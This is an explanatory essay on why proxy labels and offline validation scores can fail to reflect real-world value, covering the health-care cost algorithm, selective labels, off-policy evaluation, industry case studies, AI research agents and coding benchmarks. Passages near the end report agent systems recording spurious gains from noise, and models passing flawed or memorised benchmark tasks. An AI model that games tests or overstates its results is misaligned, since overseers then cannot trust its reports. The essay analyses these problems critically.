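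When positives are rare, a model can catch most of them and still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose one transaction in 1,000 is money laundering, and a model flags 90 per cent of the laundering and only 5 per cent of everything else. In a million transactions, it flags 900 correctly and 49,950 wrongly, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alerts are correct. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) therefore adds metrics tied to investigators' work, such as alerts per 10,000 transactions and the share of laundering a model catches when nine in ten of its alerts must be correct.

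### Health-care cost as a stand-in for health need

Engineers can adjust costs and thresholds when a loss counts the wrong errors, but this does not help when the label itself records the wrong thing. A substitute label can work well if engineers understand why it works. Caches to Caches describes MonoDepth, a system that learns to estimate distance from a single photograph without training on recorded distances. It trains on pairs of photographs from a stereo camera and learns to predict one from the other, which requires estimating how far away objects are. Understanding this also lets engineers predict that the method will fail on windows and other transparent or reflective surfaces.

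The best-known failure of a label comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Because places are expensive, hospitals and insurers use algorithms to find the patients who would benefit most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used commercial algorithm of this kind. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

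Identifying the patients who would benefit most requires estimating treatment effects. Health systems simplify this problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. The algorithm's makers simplified it again by predicting each patient's total medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims. The inputs did not include race.

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients who were in primary care at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Unusually for outside researchers, they also had the algorithm's inputs, its objective and the patients' later health records. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered whether to enrol the others above the 55th.

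Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, so the gap probably wasn't caused by how the researchers counted conditions.

The algorithm was nevertheless accurate at predicting costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of costs understated how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that this gap may come from barriers to access, such as transport and work, and from differences in how patients and doctors interact, including trust and discrimination.

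To estimate the size of the disparity, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, though a new label would not produce the same increase.

They tested new labels separately by training three models the same way on two thirds of the data and scoring them on the remaining third. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

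| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Doctors' judgement made much less difference. Among patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of risk scores.

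The original data came from one hospital, but the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to train the model on an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. On the available evidence, illness is a better proxy than cost, but it is still a proxy, because neither analysis measured who benefited from the programme.

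### Why validation could not find the fault

A validation score on held-out patients would have measured how well the model predicted costs, and it predicted them well. Comparing the scores by race would not have revealed the bias, since the predictions were about equally accurate for both races. Even a model that predicted costs perfectly would have had the same bias.

A team that used success at finding expensive patients as its validation score would have chosen the most biased model and rejected the label that identified sick patients best. In the experiment with three labels, the top group chosen by the cost model accounted for 16.5 per cent of all costs, while the group chosen by the chronic-conditions model accounted for only 12.1 per cent. Accuracy at predicting costs was the usual standard, and the Society of Actuaries used it to evaluate the ten most widely used algorithms.

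Somebody had to compare the scores with health information outside the label to find the fault. Social scientists have long made such comparisons because they often study things that nobody can observe directly. They call the thing they want to measure a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the term "proxy-construct mismatch" for the gap between the two, such as when a hospital uses readmissions to measure the quality of its care.

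*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes seven checks. The examples below apply them to a video service that uses hours watched to measure how much members enjoy its films.

| Check | Question | On the video service |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the measurements look plausible? | Do members with many hours seem to like the service? |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Do the hours include films left playing to an empty room? |
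| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures already known to be valid? | Do hours rise with answers to a well-tested survey? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up other constructs by mistake? | Do hours mostly reflect how much free time members have? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things that were not used to build it? | Do members with more hours recommend the service to friends? |
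| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people already have reason to believe about the construct? | Do hours fall when the service removes popular films? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | Does the service start to buy longer series instead of better ones? |

Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree and that no single check settles it. They treat reliability, which is whether repeated measurements agree, separately. One New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teaching effectiveness and 96 the next year. Such an experienced teacher is unlikely to change that much in a year, so the swing casts doubt on the measure. The health-care algorithm had a different fault. It captured the wrong thing, which a measure can do even when its results are perfectly repeatable.

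Checking content validity would have raised doubts about the health-care algorithm before anyone collected data. Care needs depend on how ill a patient is, whereas care costs also depend on access to care. Anyone who listed these factors would have seen that access affects the label (cost) but not the construct (need), and would have had reason to ask which patients had poor access.

The hospital already had the data needed to test predictive validity. The test is whether patients with equal scores have similar values for something related to health need that the algorithm did not use, such as blood pressure. Black and white patients with equal scores had different values. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish this test from evaluating a model on held-out data, which shows only how well the model predicts the same label for new examples.

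Convergent validity could have been falsely reassuring, because ten algorithms that all predict costs would largely agree with one another whether or not cost was a good measure of need. Jacobs and Wallach make the same point about models of reoffending that all rely on arrest records.

### Testing and choosing labels in practice

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns one of these checks into a statistical test. The user names one or more acceptable proxies for the goal and one outcome the algorithm should not be predicting, such as race. The test adjusts the predictions to each outcome, then compares the average losses. The algorithm passes if there is strong evidence that its loss is higher on the forbidden outcome than on every acceptable proxy. In an admissions example, the algorithm passed for gender but not for race. A failure is inconclusive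 because the test can miss a real difference.

The test is useful because it does not require observing the true objective. But it might not have caught the fault in the health-care algorithm, which could predict high costs much better than it predicted race and still understate the needs of Black patients. Coston recommends using the test alongside other checks.

Fraud labels have validity problems too. Coston describes a British welfare department that wanted to find fraudulent claims but used a label that recorded any inaccuracy in a claim, whether it was deliberate fraud or an honest mistake. Investigators later found that the algorithm made more errors for some groups, including groups defined by age and disability. The video service would have a similar problem if it labelled every disputed payment as fraud, because some members dispute charges after forgetting they had subscribed.

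Teams don't always check for such problems as rigorously as they check accuracy. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care about how they choose what to predict. Most had to make do with existing data. They weighed validity against how well a model could predict the label, how simple it was, what it would cost, and whether it would work elsewhere. Several had firm cut-offs for predictive performance, and one used an AUC of 0.7 to decide whether to go ahead with a project. Their standards for validity were more flexible. Guerdan and colleagues suggest this is because performance is easy to reduce to one number, whereas validity requires several kinds of evidence.

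When a label proved hard to predict, the data scientists sometimes swapped it for another. This is reasonable if both labels are equally valid, but a team that keeps swapping until its model passes a performance test tends to end up with whichever label is easiest to predict. The interviews can't show how common this swapping is, since the researchers recruited a small sample through their professional networks.

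Flexibility about validity can also be sensible. A data scientist at a maths-tutoring company decided against testing pupils more often to get better labels, because tests would take time from lessons and the stakes were low. Users can expose a fault that a metric misses. A company that built an essay-scoring tool adopted the most prominent accuracy metric in its field, and the model that did best on it never gave any essay the top mark. Some students rewrote their essays dozens of times trying to get that mark.

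### Outcomes recorded only for some people

Sometimes the label is sound but exists only for people selected by an earlier decision. Statisticians call these selective labels. In Coston's admissions example, the task is to predict whether applicants would thrive if admitted, but a college can record grades only for the students it admits.

Suppose the video service has an old rule that blocks 200 out of every 1,000 payments. Of the 800 it accepts, 16 are fraudulent. Nobody learns how many of the blocked payments were fraudulent, so the fraud rate across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 1.6 per cent, if none were, to 21.6 per cent, if all were. Collecting more data under the same rule would not narrow this range.

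Suppose that a new model would accept 100 of the blocked payments. The service loses $5,000 if half of them are fraudulent and gains 100 paying members if none are. Held-out data do not distinguish these cases, because only payments that the old rule accepted have known outcomes. A recommender's logs have a similar gap, since members seldom play films that the service did not show them.

Labelling every blocked payment as fraud would supply the missing labels, but the model would then learn to copy the old rule, and doing so would raise its validation score. Coston mentions a British medical school whose algorithm learned from past admissions decisions and screened out women and racial minorities.

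A better approach gives extra weight to accepted payments that resemble the blocked ones. It works only if the data include everything relevant that influenced the earlier decision. If staff phoned customers and blocked payments from those who sounded evasive, two payments with identical records could carry very different risks. The approach also fails if the old rule blocked every payment of a certain type, because then there are no similar accepted payments to learn from.

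The service could instead accept a random few of the payments it would normally block. If it accepted 20 of the 200, it would lose at most $2,000. If five were fraudulent, it would estimate the fraud rate among blocked payments at 25 per cent, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. A video service can afford this kind of experiment, but a court could hardly release high-risk defendants at random to see who reoffends.

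The health label that Obermeyer and colleagues tested may have a milder form of the same problem. A chronic condition usually enters a patient's record only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who seldom see a doctor can look healthier than they are. If Black patients had less access to care, as the cost data suggest, some of their illnesses probably went unrecorded. The real gap in health would then be larger than the study found, and a model trained to predict recorded conditions would still understate Black patients' needs.

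## Why a better validation score may add nothing in production

Even when the label is sound, a model can predict it better than any earlier model and still make no difference to the people who use the product. A held-out score and a live result measure different things, and a gain in one carries over to the other only under certain assumptions.

### What a held-out score estimates

A held-out score estimates a model's average loss on new records that arise in the same way as the old ones:

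L(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Here x is what the service knew when it made a recommendation, f(x) is the model's prediction, y is the recorded outcome and ℓ is the loss. All the records come from a period when the old recommender chose what members saw. Before a launch, the video service wants to know a different quantity:

Δ = V(new) − V(old)

V is the average outcome, such as hours watched or the share of members who renew, when a given recommender makes the choices.

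A lower L predicts a positive Δ only if the logs show how members would react to the new model's choices. There must also be value left to gain, and the two models must choose differently often enough to gain it. The new model must not slow the service down, and members and the rest of the system must respond to it as they did to the old one. The score must also be enough to predict how the model will behave in situations that are rare or missing in the logs. If any of these conditions fails, a larger held-out set from the same logs usually won't reveal it.

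### Reactions to films the old system did not display

The gap in a recommender's logs described earlier can make a better model score worse. Suppose the old recommender put a thriller at the top of the home page and a member played it, although they would have preferred a documentary. A new model that ranks the documentary first matches the member's preference better, but the logs show only that the member played the thriller. The new model's choice therefore counts as a mistake, and a copy of the old recommender would score higher.

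Engineers can correct for this if the old system made its choices partly at random and recorded the probability of each one. The usual method is inverse-propensity scoring (IPS), where the propensity is that recorded probability. From n displays, it estimates the new recommender's value as

V̂ = (1/n) Σ rᵢ × π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)

For display i, aᵢ is the film displayed, xᵢ is what the service knew about the member, and rᵢ is 1 if the member played the film and 0 if not. The old recommender displayed that film with probability π₀, and the new one would display it with probability π. If the new recommender would display a film twice as often as the old one did, each play of that film counts double.

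Suppose the service has two films and 1,000 logged displays:

| Film | Old probability | New probability | Displays | Plays | Weight of each play | Weighted plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 900 | 90 | 0.22 | 20 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 100 | 30 | 8 | 240 |

Members played 12 per cent of the films the old recommender showed them. The service estimates that they would play 26 per cent of the new recommender's choices, but it made this estimate without showing those choices to anyone.

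The drawback is noise. Each play of film B counts as eight, so one lucky play raises the estimate by 0.8 percentage points. If q(a) is the share of members who play film a when they see it, then

n × Var(V̂) = Σ π(a)² q(a) / π₀(a) − V²

Film B contributes 0.8² × 0.3 / 0.1 = 1.92 to the sum, and film A only 0.004. The standard error is 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a live test of the new recommender with the same number of displays. If the old recommender had displayed film B only one time in 100, film B's term would be ten times as large and the standard error would be 13.8 points. If it had never displayed film B, the logs would contain no information about that film.

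The variance grows quickly with the number of films on a page. If the old recommender had an independent one-in-ten chance of making each of the new one's five choices, it would produce the whole page once in 100,000 visits, so a play on that page would have a weight of 100,000.

*A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) describes two alternatives. The direct method trains a second model to predict how people would react. This usually reduces the noise but introduces bias wherever the second model is wrong. The doubly robust method combines the direct method with the original one to limit both noise and bias.

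They also found a case in which offline estimates picked the better algorithm more reliably than a live test. Over 10,000 trials, comparing the averages from an A/B test picked the worse of two algorithms 27.49 per cent of the time, while IPS did so 9.05 per cent of the time, using only the logs of the worse algorithm. Each IPS estimate was noisier than an A/B average, but both IPS estimates came from the same records, so their random errors tended to move together and partly cancelled out in the comparison. The errors in an A/B test don't cancel this way because its groups are independent. The two algorithms were fairly similar, which kept the IPS weights small. The result does not extend to ordinary validation scores, which ignore the probabilities of display.

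### Little left to gain

*150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) draws lessons from about 150 models at the travel site Booking.com. A blog summary with the same title lists saturation among the reasons a better model may bring no extra business. Once earlier models have captured most of the available value, a better prediction adds little.

Many validation metrics keep rising after improvements to a model stop adding value in production. One of them, mean reciprocal rank, averages 1/k over all cases, where k is the position in which the model placed the item the person chose. If a model moves that item from second place to first, the value for that case rises from 0.5 to 1. But if members of a film streaming service look through the first five films anyway, the score can double without anyone playing an extra film.

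A drop in an offline score may also change nothing in production. In *Balancing Trial and Reorder*, Kurovski, Nagy and colleagues (2026) adjusted a ranking model at the delivery company Wolt to favour shops and restaurants that a customer had not yet tried. On stored data, the mean reciprocal rank rose by 12 to 30 per cent for first orders from a shop and fell for repeat orders in five of six countries. The live conversion rate, which covers both kinds of order, did not change significantly. Customers who wanted their usual restaurant may have scrolled down to find it.

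The new model may also make the same choices as the old one in most cases. In an example from Motohashi's (2019) *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, slides on the Booking.com study, the current model is right 80 per cent of the time. A new one corrects half of its errors but makes new errors in 5 per cent of cases, so it is right 85 per cent of the time. The two models differ in only 15 per cent of cases, and switching to the new one can affect the business only in those cases.

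If the new model raised bookings by 2 per cent in those cases and they were typical of the rest, total bookings would rise by 0.3 per cent. By the sample-size formula given earlier, an ordinary A/B test would need about 44 times as many users to detect this as to detect a 2 per cent gain across all users. Booking.com's engineers compare results only where the two models disagree, which cuts the multiple to about seven, but total bookings would still rise by only 0.3 per cent.

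### Slower models and new reactions

A validation score does not measure how long users wait. In an experiment described in *150 successful machine learning models*, Booking.com slowed its service and found that about 30 per cent more delay reduced conversions by about 0.5 per cent. A model that would raise conversions by 0.4 per cent at the old speed, but adds that much delay, would therefore lower conversions slightly overall.

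An experiment with three groups can separate the two effects. The service shows the first group the model's output, runs the model for the second group but hides the output, and does not run the model for the third. The first two groups wait equally long, so comparing them shows the effect of the output. Comparing the second and third shows the effect of the delay.

People also react to the predictions. In the Booking.com study, a destination recommender's accurate predictions did not always please users, an effect the company's engineers call the uncanny valley. Motohashi suggests that predictions can be so good that they frighten people. He also suggests that a model may have specialised in attracting clicks, so people look at its recommendations but don't book.

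Other software may depend on properties of a model that the validation metric does not measure. The AUC, for instance, depends only on how a model ranks cases, so doubling every predicted probability leaves it unchanged. Suppose an advertiser pays $50 per sale and the model predicts a 2 per cent chance that showing its advertisement will lead to a sale. The advertising system then values showing it at $1. If the true chance is 1 per cent, showing it is worth only 50 cents, and the system may have passed over a better advertisement.

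*Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports a fault of this kind at the video company Kuaishou, where AgentX, a system of AI agents, experiments with recommendation models. One new model raised the AUC from 0.7737 to 0.7789, but a business review found that its live predictions were too high. The agents first increased the penalty for such errors tenfold, which barely changed the model's built-in correction. They then multiplied the predictions by the ratio of actual to predicted totals in the training data, which reduced the error on stored test data by about 23 per cent.

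It is unclear whether this repair would help live users. On the stored data, the models the agents used for the repair predicted totals about 5 per cent too low, whereas predictions in live use had been too high. With AUCs of about 0.775, they also kept only about a third of the original gain.

### Models with equal scores

Two models can have the same validation score and still behave differently in production. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call the cause underspecification. Several models do equally well on the training data and the validation score, and nothing in the training and selection procedure favours the one that will work best in production.

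Suppose that in the video service's logs, children watch cartoons before seven in the evening and adults watch dramas afterwards. One model learns to recommend cartoons according to the hour, and another according to whose profile is open. The two rules always agree in these logs, so the models score equally well on any held-out sample. When the school holidays start and children stay up later, the first model recommends dramas to them. An engineer choosing between the models by score would have had an even chance of picking the wrong one.

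This can happen even if the label is correct and every film had a chance of being shown. The remedy is to test cases where the rules give different results, such as a child's profile opened at nine in the evening. Engineers have to think of these cases themselves, because the average score doesn't reveal them.

Training the same model again can give different results, even with a fixed random seed. In the AgentX experiments by Yang and colleagues, the AUC varied between such runs with a standard deviation of 0.001 to 0.002, depending on the business setting. One run of the calibration repair collapsed to random ranking (an AUC of 0.5), while two reruns of identical code worked normally.

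### Model gains and business gains at Booking.com

Bernardi and colleagues also checked whether bigger improvements in a model's offline score had brought bigger business gains. According to passages reproduced by Motohashi, they took models that had already succeeded in a randomised trial and compared each with a newer model. For each pair, they plotted the relative change in the offline score against the relative change in a business metric, such as the conversion rate, in a live trial. The offline score was the AUC for classifiers and the mean reciprocal rank for ranking models.

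The data covered 46 models in 23 pairs, and the plot showed little or no correlation. With so few pairs, a measured correlation of zero would have a 90 per cent confidence interval from about −0.35 to 0.35. The study is therefore evidence against a strong relationship at Booking.com, but it does not rule out a modest one.

The evidence also covers only replacements for models that already worked, where saturation is most likely. Every family of models at the company had brought business value, and projects that used machine learning tended to bring higher returns than other successful projects. Bernardi and colleagues concluded that offline performance is "just a health check". On their evidence, a bad offline score is a reason to stop, but launching a model takes more than a slight improvement in its score.

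### Which offline metrics tracked sales at OTTO

A team can choose among its offline metrics if it knows which ones have moved with live results. The direct way to find out is to put several models with different scores into production at once, but this takes a lot of resources. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, present a method that needs fewer, which they tested at OTTO, a German online shop, over two weeks in 2024.

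They trained one model with two losses, one for predicting which products people click and one for predicting which they order. During training, they varied the weights on the two losses at random and gave the weights to the model as an input, so that they could later make it favour clicks or orders by changing that input. They split OTTO's users into five equal groups, each with a different setting. Each group received about 5.3 million impressions, or displays of recommendations.

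The two offline metrics were recall@20 and order density. Recall@20 is the share of clicked products that the model had ranked among its first 20. Order density is the share of those correctly ranked products that people then ordered. The table shows the estimated percentage change in each live outcome for a 1 per cent rise in the offline metric.

| Offline metric | Live outcome | Change | 95% interval |
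|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@20 | Clicks per impression | +0.90% | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Order density | Orders per click | +1.26% | 0.33 to 2.19 |
| Recall@20 × order density | Units sold | +0.76% | 0.56 to 0.97 |
| Recall@20 | Orders per click | −0.20% | −0.37 to −0.04 |

A setting with 1 per cent more recall produced 0.9 per cent more clicks, but each click was 0.2 per cent less likely to lead to an order. Together, these figures imply about 0.7 per cent more orders per impression, so favouring clicks was the better way for OTTO to sell more products.

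The result is encouraging but narrow, despite the large number of impressions. The experiment tested only five values of one tuning parameter in one model. Recall and order density moved in opposite directions across those values, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also can't show that a new model with higher recall would lead to more sales. The intervals may be too narrow, because the analysis treats impressions as independent, although impressions from the same person are likely to be similar.

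OTTO's result probably differed from Booking.com's because its offline metrics closely resembled the live outcomes: one counted clicks in stored data, and the other counted orders after clicks. Booking.com compared different models and related their accuracy to business results, which is a less direct link. Wilm and Normann also offer a version of their method for models with only one training loss. It adds an artificial loss that pushes the predictions towards treating all products alike. Engineers can then serve deliberately weakened versions and measure how much live performance falls.

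### Published successes

A model that does better offline sometimes also does better in production. *Scaling and Stabilizing Large-Scale Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Walmart replaced the model that finds candidate products for each search. On stored data, the new model found 4 per cent more of the products that exactly matched a search. It changed the first ten results for 20.85 per cent of search traffic. Human reviewers rated the new results 7.34 per cent better than the old ones on NDCG@5, a score for the first five results that gives more credit to relevant products near the top. In a live A/B test, gross revenue rose by 0.50 per cent (p = 0.03).

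Walmart avoided one of the failures described above by having human annotators judge whether products matched a search, so the offline score did not depend on which products the old system had displayed. The old system also had room for improvement, since training the same type of model on newer data alone produced two thirds of the offline gain.

Only the model with the best overall offline results went live, so the test does not show whether revenue rises with the offline score. The newer data alone might have raised revenue as much. The revenue estimate is also imprecise. A gain of 0.50 per cent with a p-value of 0.03 implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.95 per cent.

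Companies have more reason to publish successes than failures, which can make offline scores look more reliable than they are. Suppose 100 teams run live tests as precise as Walmart's. Twenty of their new models truly raise revenue by 0.3 per cent, and the other 80 have no effect. A result has to reach about 0.45 per cent to count as a statistically significant gain. On average, about five of the useful models and two of the useless ones would reach it. If only those seven teams published, readers would see only successes, and every reported gain would be larger than any true effect.

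*Applying deep learning to Airbnb search* (2019), a blog summary of a paper by Airbnb engineers, reports that offline scores and bookings rose over a series of launches. It also quotes the engineers' admission that more of their attempts failed than succeeded. The first neural network they put into production had no effect on bookings.

Selective publication could therefore explain why papers report so few failures, and it could partly explain why the gains they report are so large. It probably doesn't explain the improvement in Walmart's search results, which was far too large to be luck, but it could have inflated the revenue figure. It is less likely to have biased OTTO's result, because Wilm and Normann reported all five settings. Nobody can estimate the overall bias without knowing how many models companies tested but did not write about.

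### Agents that run the experiments

AI agents now do much of this model research, and offline improvements have become common. The AgentX agents read papers, propose changes, write the code, train the models and use the results to plan further experiments. Over about 25 days, they completed 636 experiments that changed a model, and 560 of the new models had a higher AUC than the business's existing model.

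The 88 per cent figure is not a success rate, as Yang and colleagues point out. Many experiments began with a model that an earlier experiment had already improved, so a change that did nothing, or even some harm, could still leave the model above the baseline. In the longest-running setting, only 7 of 77 follow-up experiments beat every earlier model in their line. Of 120 experiments that combined earlier changes, only 5 did.

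A model also counted as better if its AUC beat the baseline by more than one millionth, although the standard deviation between identical runs was at least a thousand times as large. A retrained copy of the existing model would therefore beat its own recorded score about half the time by chance. In one setting, 19 of 47 experiments beat the baseline, but the largest gain was 0.0018 and the standard deviation was 0.0011, so noise could explain all 19 gains. The best result in the longest-running setting was too large to be noise, with an AUC gain of 0.024, more than ten times the standard deviation.

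Live results are available for the five most recent models to reach a launch review, the meeting that decides whether to release a model.

| Change to the model | Live gain against the control group |
|---|---|
| Adaptive attention temperature | 10–15% in acquisition efficiency |
| New combination of attention modules | 15–20% in advertising spending in a target segment |
| Removal of training objectives not used in live predictions | 0.3–0.8% in watch time, with about 10% less computation |
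| Hierarchical aggregation with calibration | 0.5–1% in daily active users and 3–4% in follows on one page |
| Method transferred from another business setting | 5–10% in advertising spending in a target segment |

These gains would be valuable if they lasted, but Yang and colleagues report only ranges, with no confidence intervals. They do not say how many models went into live tests or how many of those failed. Dividing five by 560 does not give a success rate, because five is the number of recent reviews they chose to report, not the number of models that passed.

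The records of a similar system at the Chinese games company NetEase have the same gap. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) reports 1,586 completed offline evaluations and nine launch reviews. All nine reviews had positive live results, and eight reported between 1.0 and 1.7 per cent more viewing time. Engineers chose which models to test live, but the records don't show how many they tested or which offline experiment led to each live result.

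Zhang and colleagues also describe how such a system can record progress that isn't real. When a model scores well enough in a single run, AutoLR uses it as the starting point for later experiments. Suppose the current model's true score is 0.800 and a useless change scores 0.802 by luck. AutoLR keeps the change. If another useless change later scores 0.804, AutoLR keeps that too, and the record shows improvement while the true score stays at 0.800. AutoLR has an optional check against noise between runs, but it was off in the configuration Zhang and colleagues audited, and they can't tell how much of the recorded progress was real.

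Because engineers still decide which models to test on users, the immediate effect of such errors is wasted experiments. But agents can produce candidates much faster than a company can test them live. The AgentX agents finished about 25 offline experiments a day, while a service has only enough members to run a few large renewal tests at once.

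## Language models: benchmark scores and useful work

A member's rating of a film is a single number, so a program can compare it with a model's prediction. If the video service asks a language model to describe the film, or to fix the software that plays it, many different answers would be acceptable, and nobody can list them all in advance. Developers therefore need a grader, which may be a person, another model or a set of automatic tests. The grader is also a proxy, because it can reject a good answer or accept a bad one.

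Code offers the clearest evidence because its testing, review and release all leave records. The *Research Update* (2025) from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, includes a task to write a function that cuts a passage out of a text without splitting an emoji. A computer may store an emoji as several characters. The function's human author also wrote 26 tests for it. Code that passes them works in the cases tested, but it may be hard to read or lack documentation, so the project's maintainers, the people who look after its code, might reject it. Even a function they accept may go unused.

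### Faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a reported issue that a programmer later resolved. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. Tests that the model doesn't see then check that the issue is fixed and that the rest of the program still works. The score is the share of tasks on which the model's code passes every test.

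OpenAI chose the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after engineers had screened 1,699 candidates for faults. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the audited tasks.

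In 35.5 per cent of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a model that solved the problem under another name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things the description left out. For example, one original fix dealt with three issues and its tests covered all three, but the model's task description covered only one.

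The 59.4 per cent amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16 per cent of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of tasks were flawed. OpenAI audited the tasks most likely to have faulty tests, so its percentage does not apply to the rest. Still, a model that failed those 82 tasks and solved all the others would score 83.6 per cent, less than three points above the best score at the time.

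GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not mention. The setting appeared in GPT-5.2's written reasoning, along with a note that a later version of the software might have added it. The tasks and their solutions are public, and companies train models on public code. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three reproduced exact details of some tasks or their original fixes. The benchmark was no longer truly held-out data, so OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

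OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). Some tests were too strict, and others were so loose that incomplete solutions passed.

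The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 27.4 per cent of the tasks were broken, the top model must have passed broken tasks making up at least 7.7 per cent of the benchmark. The score alone doesn't show whether it solved those tasks properly, guessed what the tests checked for, or passed because the tests were loose.

### From passing tests to acceptance

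In August 2025, METR reported on an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that attempted 18 programming tasks. The agent's code passed all the human-written tests in 38 per cent of attempts. METR reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared project that others can review before merging. It judged that none was ready to merge, and most lacked adequate tests or documentation.

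Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. METR estimated that these four needed an average of 26 more minutes of human work, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the tasks had typically taken the original developers. Four is also a small sample, and even if half of all such pull requests were ready to merge, a sample of four would have a one-in-16 chance of including none.

A larger study from March by METR (2026) suggests that half is about right. It covered five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 of the models' pull requests without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, after METR adjusted for the reviewers' inconsistency. Their reasons ranged from poor style to code that broke other parts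 of the program or did not solve the problem.

Maintainers are noisy graders too. When METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68 per cent. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with acceptable solutions to 34 per cent of the tasks scored 50 per cent. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

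The 68 per cent baseline is uncertain because it is based on only 47 changes, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. A 95 per cent interval runs from about 55 to 81 per cent, so the model in the example could score anywhere from 42 to 62 per cent. Even with a baseline of 55 per cent, the average gap would be more than 15 points.

METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the faults, and newer models may also do better.

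Acceptance doesn't prove that code is good either, because programmers may have to rework it after merging. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) found that code written by agents in open-source projects changed more after merging than code written by people.

### Time saved and value added

An agent can write acceptable code without saving anyone time, since a person has to instruct it and check the result. METR tested this between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks in their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. When allowed AI, they mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (95 per cent interval: 2 to 39 per cent). Leading models at the time could solve 40 to 52 per cent of SWE-bench Verified.

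The developers believed AI had saved them time, and overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points on average. In a note on how to communicate the result, METR (2025) calls people's poor judgement of the time saved a much more robust finding than the slowdown.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial and 4 per cent less for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and the first runs from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish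 in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

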